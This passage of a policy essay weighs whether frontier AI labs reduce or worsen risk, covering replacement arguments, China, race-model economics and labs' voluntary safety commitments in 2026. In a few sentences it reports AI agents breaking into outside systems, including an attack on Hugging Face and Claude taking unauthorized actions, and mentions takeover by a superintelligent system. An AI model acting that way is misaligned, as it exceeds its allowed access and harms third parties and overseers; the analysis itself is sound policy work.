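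The same problem arises with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have ongoing, employee-like access to a lab. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and later that month the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic may have influenced the accord, but after the attack on Hugging Face that summer, officials had their own reasons to want independent evaluators inside the labs.

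Dubach expects rivals to copy Anthropic less as it competes harder with them for revenue and contracts, whereas Amodei expects leadership to give it more influence. Both could be right, for different practices. A company can easily publish more safety research to please recruits. Slowing down is harder, since many of those recruits also want to work on the best model.

Competition can also change how a lab behaves. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. According to 杨, Zarkesh attributes the change to competitive pressure. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with doing important alignment research, advancing the debate on regulation, and making real sacrifices, such as delaying its next training run.

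The evidence that OpenAI sped up Google's AI development seems stronger than the evidence that Anthropic made OpenAI or Google safer. Google's reaction to ChatGPT was quick, expensive and hard to explain in any other way. The similarity between the labs' safety frameworks has at least two good explanations, and a framework lowers the risk only if a lab follows it even when doing so hurts its business. Anthropic's influence would be better supported if a rival gave up revenue to match its safety practices when no government had asked it to and no accident had just happened.

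### If the worse builder is China

The argument sounds most persuasive when the alternative to an American lab is an authoritarian state, but then it supports American leadership in general much more than it supports any one lab. If either Anthropic or OpenAI had stopped in November 2026, the other would have led, with Google close behind. A lab that cites China as its reason for building has to show that the American lead would shrink noticeably if that lab stopped.

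The size of that lead is uncertain. The Chinese lag on the Artificial Analysis index depends heavily on which version of the index is used, and even the larger figure, 12 points, is not much more than Google gained in three weeks with one new model. A single good release might therefore close a gap of that size, and nobody can reliably convert the gap into months. Distillation may also make it cheaper for Chinese companies to follow American models than to advance the frontier themselves. If so, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too.

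China's published aims are ambitious but do not amount to a race for superintelligence. In a 2017 plan, the government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy and less control over technology than in the nuclear arms race.

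Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named it as an ultimate goal in September 2025, although Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed the call to prohibit it a month later. The Chinese government has not announced a race, but the public record cannot rule out a secret effort like the United States' Manhattan Project.

Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". US officials have helped promote it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The US-associated actors also include technology companies, which do much of the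 lobbying and benefit if Congress believes regulation would help China. Yet the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

People with an interest in a claim can still be right. The replacement argument also needs only that Chinese companies would keep going if American ones stopped, which they could do for ordinary commercial reasons even if China isn't racing. But their speed matters, because a follower that wants better products will probably take longer to build superintelligence than a state that believes its survival is at stake. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start to race if it comes to believe the American story, in which case repeating the story would have helped make it true.

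The claim also depends on what "worse" means. Someone may reasonably prefer that an elected government, and not the Chinese Communist Party, controls a very powerful AI system, but that is an argument about who holds power. If the danger is that nobody can control the system, the builder's nationality matters only as far as one country's engineers are more careful than the other's. An official should therefore ask for separate values of *d* for abuse of power and for loss of control, because the two may be very different.

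Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined the two in June 2024. He argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" some of its time to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned. The plan also has a practical difficulty, because a lead improves safety only if someone uses the time for alignment, and a lab with an American rival close behind cannot use its country's six-month lead this way without losing its own place. The labs would have to slow down together, or a government would have to make them.

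### If a lab passes the test

Even if a lab lowers the total risk, some people would say it should not do the dangerous work itself. Philosophers have argued about this since before AI labs existed.

*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), the Polish translation of a paper the philosopher Jonathan Glover first published in English in 1975, begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, "If I don't do it, someone else will." Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa used the same reasoning. Glover observes that the argument could excuse almost anything, because somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

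Yet Glover finds the argument hard to refute for a *consequentialist*, someone who judges actions only by their results. Pomona College's course summary *Making No Difference* (2021) says that, on his view, an action that would truly make no difference isn't wrong. *If I don't do it somebody else will*, on the website Butterflies and Wheels, discusses British prime minister Tony Blair's 2002 remark that someone else would supply the arms if Britain didn't, and argues that even consequentialism can't justify this reasoning. Glover seems to be right that it sometimes can. His more useful point is that people claim to make no difference far more often than the claim is true.

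In Glover's best-known example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit has now done any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of each villager's loss, which adds up to one lunch. The same reasoning applies to a lab's speed. If a lab adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction, nobody would notice the change in their own chance of survival, but across eight billion people it amounts to eight million expected deaths.

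Glover also points out that when the scientist takes the job, the work becomes more respectable among colleagues, and any later protest by the scientist looks hypocritical. A refusal on principle can have the opposite effect. He accepts that an obscure scientist with a family to feed may have too little influence for this to matter. The founders of AI labs have more influence, because investors and young researchers watch what they do. When people famous for fearing AI start an AI company, they show others that a conscientious person can do this work.

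Small effects can also set off more of the same, as when a few people sell a currency and frighten others into selling. Glover calls these *spirals*. The sequence from DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic and xAI looks rather like one, since each new safety-minded lab gave someone else a reason to start another.

Some critics would reject the whole calculation. Glover names their view after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a related idea with the case of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job. Williams thought George's deepest commitments gave him a strong reason to refuse anyway. Glover replies that this protects one person's moral purity while other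 people suffer for it, and he has a point when billions of lives are at stake. If a lab made everyone safer, an informed public would have good reason to want it to exist.

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013) compares what a worker does with what a replacement would have done. A charity doctor who saves ten lives a week, but whose replacement would have saved nine, makes a difference of one life a week. By the same logic, an altruistic engineer at an oil company does no extra harm if someone else would have done the job just as harmfully, and does good by giving away the salary. MacAskill does not extend this argument to working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

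His reasoning fits an employee better than a founder. An oil company has a certain number of jobs and will fill them. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI or left the field, nobody would have had to take Anthropic's place, and there might have been one fewer frontier lab. Someone considering an ordinary job at an existing lab can more easily argue that someone else would fill it, though even that is doubtful for the rare researcher whom every lab wants.

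MacAskill's main historical example, Oskar Schindler, also counts against a lab in the lead. Schindler ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than his replacement would have. A lab that followed his example would do its most dangerous work more slowly than its rivals, which is hard to reconcile with having the top-ranked model.

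MacAskill admits that people who enter a harmful industry with good intentions may come to share their colleagues' values. He suggests that they announce their intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing, or bind themselves with a legal deed. Anthropic's pledge to halt was a public announcement, and the company could remove it.

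## Measuring how much of the risk comes from competition

Changing the competition between labs would make everybody safer if they hurry mainly because they have rivals, but not if they would go nearly as fast alone. Economists have tried to separate the two cases with models that specify what each lab gains and loses from speed. They then look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no lab would do better by changing only its own. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, but anyone can read those and dispute them more easily than a chief executive's private reasons for rushing.

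### Skimping on safety to come first

*Racing to the Precipice*, an early and influential model published in 2013 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

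In the harshest version of the model, a team gets nothing from either a rival's safe victory or a disaster. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/*n*. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader must keep its level of safety no higher than its lead over the second team. Otherwise, the second team could overtake it by skipping safety. With *n* teams, the average lead is 1/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as teams join.

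| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Average chance if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous, and so does knowing more about them, but hostility matters even more in this example. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, two uninformed teams would both choose complete safety. Musk showed the more dangerous attitude in 2016, when he dreaded a DeepMind victory.

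The result about information is the weaker of the two. The 2022 draft *Information Hazards in AI Races* found that knowing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. The teams in the 2013 model also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward a rival for holding back.

### A race between two labs

Two sensible labs can end up in a race from which both expect a net loss. In a small example, the winner gets a prize worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would cost each lab $2 trillion. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both labs hold back, 30 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a lab that races alone wins the prize, while labs that make the same choice have equal chances of winning it.

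If both race, each expects 0.6 × $500 billion − 0.4 × $2 trillion, which is a loss of $500 billion. The other results follow in the same way:

| What one lab expects | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The lab holds back | +$375 billion | −$600 billion |
| The lab races | +$100 billion | −$500 billion |

A lab should hold back if its rival does, because $375 billion is more than $100 billion. But if its rival races, the lab should race too, because losing $500 billion is better than losing $600 billion. Both labs holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other.

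*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is each player's best choice whatever the rival does. Some lab leaders have also described preferences closer to those in the table. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that at Davos in January 2026, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Amodei said he "would prefer that". Such statements are easy to make, but they at least suggest that the two men would rather not race if their rivals paused.

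This calculation changes only the amount that each lab would lose in a catastrophe. If its rival is racing, a lab that joins the race gains an expected $300 billion of prize money (0.6 × $500 billion) and adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Racing stops being the best reply when the loss is above $3 trillion, because 10 per cent of the loss then exceeds $300 billion.

| Each lab's loss in a catastrophe | Best reply to a rival that holds back | Best reply to a rival that races |
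|---|---|---|
| Below $900 billion | Race | Race |
| $900 billion to $3 trillion | Hold back | Race |
| Above $3 trillion | Hold back | Hold back |

Limited liability therefore keeps a lab worth $2 trillion in the range where a race sustains itself once started, unless the lab's founders also fear for their lives.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

The finance researcher David Tan goes further and argues that no loss would be large enough to stop the race. In a model first posted in December 2025, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes two players who could each deploy artificial general intelligence. If the winner takes everything, their payoffs are:

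Deploy first: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − π) × D

Here π is the chance that the AI is safe, V is the value of the prize, D is each player's loss in a catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment. A player deploys if going first is better than going second. The expected loss, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves π × V − I. The player therefore deploys whenever V is greater than I/π.

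For instance, suppose the AI has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, deployment costs $100 billion, the prize is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe costs each player $3 trillion. Going first then brings an expected loss of $300 billion (700 − 900 − 100), and going second a loss of $900 billion. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe raises these losses to $1.2 trillion and $1.8 trillion. Everyone is worse off, but going first is still $600 billion better than going second.

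Players deploy at an expected loss when the prize falls within a range that Tan calls the "suicide region". In this example it runs from $143 billion, where going first starts to beat going second, to $1.43 trillion, where deployment breaks even. If a catastrophe costs twice as much, the upper end rises to $2.7 trillion but the lower end doesn't change, so players still deploy at all the same prizes, but at an expected loss for more of them.

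The result depends on the assumption, in the second line, that a player who waits still faces the full chance of catastrophe because its rival deploys at once and just as dangerously. In Tan's formula for π, more time for research makes AI safer, but the players never compare deploying now with both deploying later.

A small change in the assumptions makes the size of the loss matter again. Suppose there is some chance that the rival also waits, and that nobody gains or loses while both do. The waiting player's expected loss then falls from $900 billion in proportion to that chance, and waiting is better than going first once the chance exceeds two-thirds. If a catastrophe costs $6 trillion instead of $3 trillion, the threshold falls to one-third. A larger potential loss now strengthens the case for waiting, because waiting can help to avoid the catastrophe.

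In the two-lab table, the second racer raised the danger from 30 to 40 per cent. If the danger had stayed at 30 per cent, racing would have been the best reply to a racing rival however large the loss, as in Tan's model. A lab leader who says that stopping would change nothing also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, and an official can ask for evidence of that. Tan defends the assumption as a description of a race already under way, where each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted. That seems reasonable for the last weeks before a launch, but much less so for a decision made a year earlier.

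A lab has more reason to race if it believes its rivals are careless. If it thinks its own AI has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 per cent, going first looks better by a further 10 per cent of D, or $300 billion. Tan calls this extra amount the "saviour premium", and it expresses the replacement argument in algebra. It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of catastrophe have the most reason to hurry.

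Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the prize would remain. This prediction had a mild test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, but that was far short of quitting the race.

### More labs and bigger budgets

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same willingness to race at a loss without assuming that one player chooses when to deploy. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of coming first, while safety lowers the chance that the winning AI causes doom but delays its arrival.

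In this model, firms expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they expect to lose and race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

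Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on the critical size. In markets with few firms, extra resources can make the technology safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Beyond the critical size, they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one.

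Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes all of them put more into speed, which agrees with the 2013 result. But Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), found the reverse in a different model, where players compete through an unsafe activity that kills them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two players, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which activity levels can last.

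Fewer labs would therefore probably mean less danger, but this isn't settled. The models' results are more consistent for the step from one lab to two, when racing begins. But a government that starts with three leading labs and several more behind them can't choose between having one lab and having two.

In a May 2026 working paper, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show that competition may push firms to deploy too early but may also make them wait, since each can learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk itself. Google's rush to answer ChatGPT suggests that frontier firms do little of this waiting.

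### When both labs would hold back

In most of these models a lab chooses only once, whereas real labs watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. A disaster can't happen as long as the most capable AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it gets ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and in most versions of the model the danger grows as the gap widens. *Pacing* means advancing AI only as fast as safety research advances.

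In the version where the danger is constant once AI is ahead, the outcome depends on two numbers. Suppose a firm's profits grow by 60 per cent a year from its own progress at full speed and shrink by 40 per cent a year from its rival's. A firm that paces itself for safety moves at half speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent if both pace. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm adds 30 percentage points to its annual profit growth by racing too, because its own progress then contributes 60 per cent a year instead of 30.

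| Yearly rate of disaster once AI is ahead of safety | Stable outcomes between the two firms |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing only |
| 10% to 30% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 30% | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The growth rates are invented, but the three ranges come from Fudenberg and Koh's theorem and match the pattern in the two-lab example. Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, because a firm then gives up less growth by not outpacing it. Patience also favours pacing if the danger rises during a race. Between 10 and 30 per cent, both firms would prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone may only lose its lead.

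Holding back works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. If a firm can develop a model in secret and deploy it later, it can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, firms will then keep holding back only if the delay before deployment is short enough. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, which is a bad sign for holding back.

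*Racing to Ruin*, which the same economists wrote a month earlier, deals with firms that stop permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends in every equilibrium. If the news travels very slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same is true however fast the news travels if each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be the type that never stops. Faster news doesn't always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait to see its rival stop first.

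### What the race adds in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how much competition contributes to the risk. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three equal labs during a "takeoff" that begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

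Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, spends 5 per cent on safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. Going slower helps because it gives safety researchers more time to learn. A year of their work removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later stage.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that gives every lab the same research share, chosen to maximise the labs' combined value:

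| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

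One way to see why the labs go so fast is to ask how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, a rate that adds up over time. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 12 per cent over a year, which means about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Under a common rule, a month's delay only postpones everyone's profits, so the labs accept it if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab demands 8.3 points:

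N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits. κ (kappa) is how strongly arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π now stands for the prize's share of the industry's value.

The term N × r contains the hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy all three labs' businesses, but each lab counts only its own loss, so it demands three times as much safety in return for the same delay, 0.75 points instead of 0.25. The other 7.5 points come from the contest, because a lab that arrives a month earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning.

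### How much of the gap the contest explains

The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent under the race and 6 per cent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. If speed no longer won a prize, the chance would fall to 12 per cent, so removing the competition would close 63 points, or 91 per cent, of the gap.

The answer is very different in the other order. If each lab first had to count the whole danger its research adds, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. Removing the contest after that would close only the last 27 points, or 39 per cent of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the damage finds every reason for speed three times as persuasive. Gan therefore also reports the average of the two orders, and repeats the exercise for a less dangerous technology:

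| Share of the gap that the contest explains | If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe | If racing carries a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The 65 per cent figure rests on assumptions, so a legislator should not quote it as a measurement of the AI industry. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its judgement to choose the 18 months and the 75 per cent for a worked example. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then works out how strong the competition would have to be to make them do so. On that assumption, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. That is believable for a market where customers can switch, but nobody has measured it.

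The labs in the model are also very patient. Their cost of waiting is 0.25 per cent a month, or about 3 per cent a year, which is what a safe government might pay to borrow. Anthropic, which has promised its suppliers far more than it holds in cash, is probably less patient. If its need for money raised its cost of waiting to 2 per cent a month, N × r would be 6 points, and competition would have to account for only 2.3 of the 8.3 points.

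The result also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Once the chance of catastrophe at full speed falls below about 12 per cent, the 0.75 points from N × r are enough for labs to spend half their computing power on capability, so competition is not needed to explain that spending. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though these do not assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the model's figure.

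This measurement depends on the assumption that time makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, the delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following the common rule. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which is close to what Gan assumes. Someone who thinks alignment research is making no progress should expect any delay to reduce the risk much less.

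### One careful lab, or more spending on safety

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk only modestly. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two go from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. The Chicago researchers are more hopeful and expect rivals to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may even speed up in response to a small slowdown when the prize is small compared with what they already have.

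Spending more on safety reduces the risk by a larger amount, though the labs undo some of the gain. If all three raised their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, but capability research would rise to 75 per cent of computing power. Safer development makes speed less dangerous, so the labs choose to go faster. For the same reason, Gan expects the race to continue under the White House accord, which asks for audits but doesn't limit pace.

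*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds a practical reason for doubt. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a model is becoming too dangerous. These tests are useful mainly if the lab can then hold the model back, and a lab in a close race may not be able to.

In theory, publishing every discovery immediately would slow the labs as much as the common rule would, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

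### Where the models agree

| Model | What each lab chooses | Whether labs can react to each other | The assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | A level of safety, once | No | Safety costs speed, and the winner takes all |
| Tan | Whether to deploy first | Only by deploying | The rival deploys just as dangerously if a lab waits |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to split resources between speed and safety | No | Resources are scarce |
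| Fudenberg and Koh, August | When to stop for good | Yes, possibly after a delay | Nobody can restart |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September | Speed, at every moment | Yes | Only the most capable AI is dangerous |
| Gan | A fixed share of computing power | No | Time makes AI safer, and the contest is strong enough to explain the assumed speed |

All six models support the conclusion that, when the danger is high enough, the labs themselves would do better if they all held back than if they all raced. An executive who says the company would welcome a limit on all labs may therefore be telling the truth without being especially public-spirited. Several of the models also show that a lab can rationally join a race that it expects will leave it worse off, if it believes its rivals will race anyway.

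Gan's results and the pacing example differ on whether great danger stops a race by itself. In the pacing example, the two firms would no longer race permanently at a hazard of 30 per cent a year. Gan's labs still race at a hazard of about 92 per cent a year, equivalent to 75 per cent over 18 months.

The two models differ mostly in how much of the danger one lab can remove by pausing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced AI is dangerous, so the leading lab can end the danger for a while by pausing. In Gan's model, each lab is dangerous separately, so a lab that pauses removes only its own third of the danger. The break-ins of 2026 came from four labs, which fits Gan's model for accidents of that kind. Fudenberg and Koh's model would better fit a takeover by the first superintelligent system.

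Information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. Teams that learn their rivals' capabilities before making a single choice may cut corners to stay ahead, while firms that can watch each other over time can agree to slow down and notice if one cheats. An official who wants more transparency should therefore focus most on what labs are doing now, and somewhat less on publishing who is ahead.

None of the models includes much of what happens inside a lab. Each company is a single decision-maker with one goal, and has no board, worried staff or founder who overrules them. The models also generally assume that rivals agree on how dangerous the technology is, but Zuckerberg and Amodei do not. This could make the models too optimistic about voluntary restraint, since a lab that thinks the danger is small will race even when the others would rather slow down.

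Gan's model also leaves out the public. Each lab weighs only its own losses, so the hazard externality in the model covers only the harm to other labs. The common rule is the pace that three companies would choose together for their own benefit, and it still carries a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 480 million expected deaths if catastrophe meant extinction. The rule also requires the labs to stop nearly all capability research for more than five years. If they would accept only one extra year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent, even with no race between them.

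## Checking what the companies' own restraint achieves

If the economic models are roughly right, the labs would all be better off holding back together, and a lab that slows down alone reduces the danger much less. Anthropic and OpenAI have each held something back in 2026 anyway, without a law that made them do it. Five questions help to judge a promise of this kind:

1. What exactly does the company promise?
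2. Who outside the company can check that it keeps the promise?
3. What does keeping it cost?
4. What would release the company from it?
5. How much delay or safety does it buy?

A costly promise is better evidence that the company means it, but the company also has more reason to drop it later. The cost is also a poor guide to the benefit, because a lab can give up a lot of revenue and barely delay dangerous AI.

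### Promises the labs have changed

In September 2023 Anthropic promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. The company was then worth about $4 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blogger's timeline of its commitments. By early 2026 Dubach put its value at $380 billion. Version 3.0 of the policy, released that February, dropped the pledge. In its place Anthropic publishes "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it grades itself against.

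Anthropic justified the change with a version of the replacement argument. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay dangerous work while it has a clear lead, until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The commitment ends if a rival catches up, which could happen quickly. Google's best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose by 10 points in three weeks this autumn.

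The other two leading labs have similar escape clauses. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework may depend on whether other companies adopt similar protections.

These exits aren't unreasonable, since an unconditional promise could hand the lead to a careless competitor. But each lab decides for itself whether its rivals' safeguards are good enough, so one reckless company could give all the others an excuse to loosen their own safeguards.

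Promises to devote resources to safety have had problems too. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It dissolved the team ten months later. Press reports said the team had never received that much computing power, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

Anthropic has a better record with promises to add safeguards. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections its policy required for more dangerous models, although it had not established that the model needed them. But days earlier it had narrowed the security standard so that the standard no longer covered some insiders. In 2026 the company held back its strongest model because of safety concerns. The Next Web recounts that it later released a version of that model, four days before filing to sell shares. The timing may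 have been a coincidence, or the safeguards may have been ready by then. Outsiders cannot tell, which is a good reason to have someone independent inside the company.

### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He said AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models.

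His plan has three steps. In the first, each lab hosts embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks similarly. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination raises legal problems. In the third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

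Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, the only one specific enough for an outsider to test. Amodei writes that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. This does little to slow the company down, since watching a training run doesn't make it take longer. But evaluators can check whether the company keeps promises that outsiders can't verify, such as a promise to delay. Legislators should ask whether evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission.

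Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow AI development the same day (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Hassabis had already made a conditional offer at Davos in January. All four men's companies signed the White House accord 17 days after Amodei's essay, but their other actions varied.

| Who | What he endorsed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
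| Amodei | Evaluators at Anthropic now, limits on pace for everyone later | Evaluators began work, and Anthropic delayed a training run |
| Altman | Amodei's call to slow down | OpenAI put off its share sale |
| Musk | Amodei's call to slow down | xAI signed the accord |
| Hassabis | In January, probably a pause if every competitor paused too; in July, "urgent action" on safeguards | Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities |

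The last entry, from *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), describes the process that worried Amodei most. Hassabis's offer depended on every competitor pausing, and they had not, so the entry does not make him a hypocrite.

For the same reason, the endorsements are weak evidence of restraint. Under a limit on all labs, each would keep its place in the race, and endorsing such a limit requires no sacrifice until it exists. Musk called for a pause in 2023 too, while he was setting up xAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, gave a better standard when he told Fortune (2026) that the labs need "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

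### Anthropic's November measures

Anthropic's first slowdown of the year came before Amodei's essay. After its models broke into outside systems, the company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. This requirement is useful because it ties the end of the slowdown to a result instead of a date.

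On 30 November Amodei announced four further measures. The main one is a delay to *pretraining*, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next generation of models in November and will now wait until January at the earliest. It wants the time to improve the models' alignment and to protect their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no incident prompted the decision.

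| Measure | Cost to Anthropic | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | A later start in a close race | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment |
| No general release of new frontier models | Some launches have slipped | Anthropic's filters against misuse improve |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help with capabilities research | Slower research after each new model | Anthropic ends the experiment |
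| More than 100 technical staff moved to safety work | Fewer people improving capabilities | Anthropic moves them back |

Anthropic decides when each of these restraints ends. The first two have conditions, but to tell whether they have been met, an outsider would need to know how much progress is enough. During the pause on releases, Anthropic still sells Claude Fable 5.2, which topped the Artificial Analysis ranking in mid-November, so for now it gives up less by pausing than it would if a rival had a better model.

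Shareholders provide a weak check. Anthropic's shares had been trading for 11 days when Amodei made the announcement, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, but they would probably care more about a delay Anthropic had hidden than one it had exaggerated. The embedded evaluators are better placed to check the start date, the 14-day wait and what the reassigned staff are doing.

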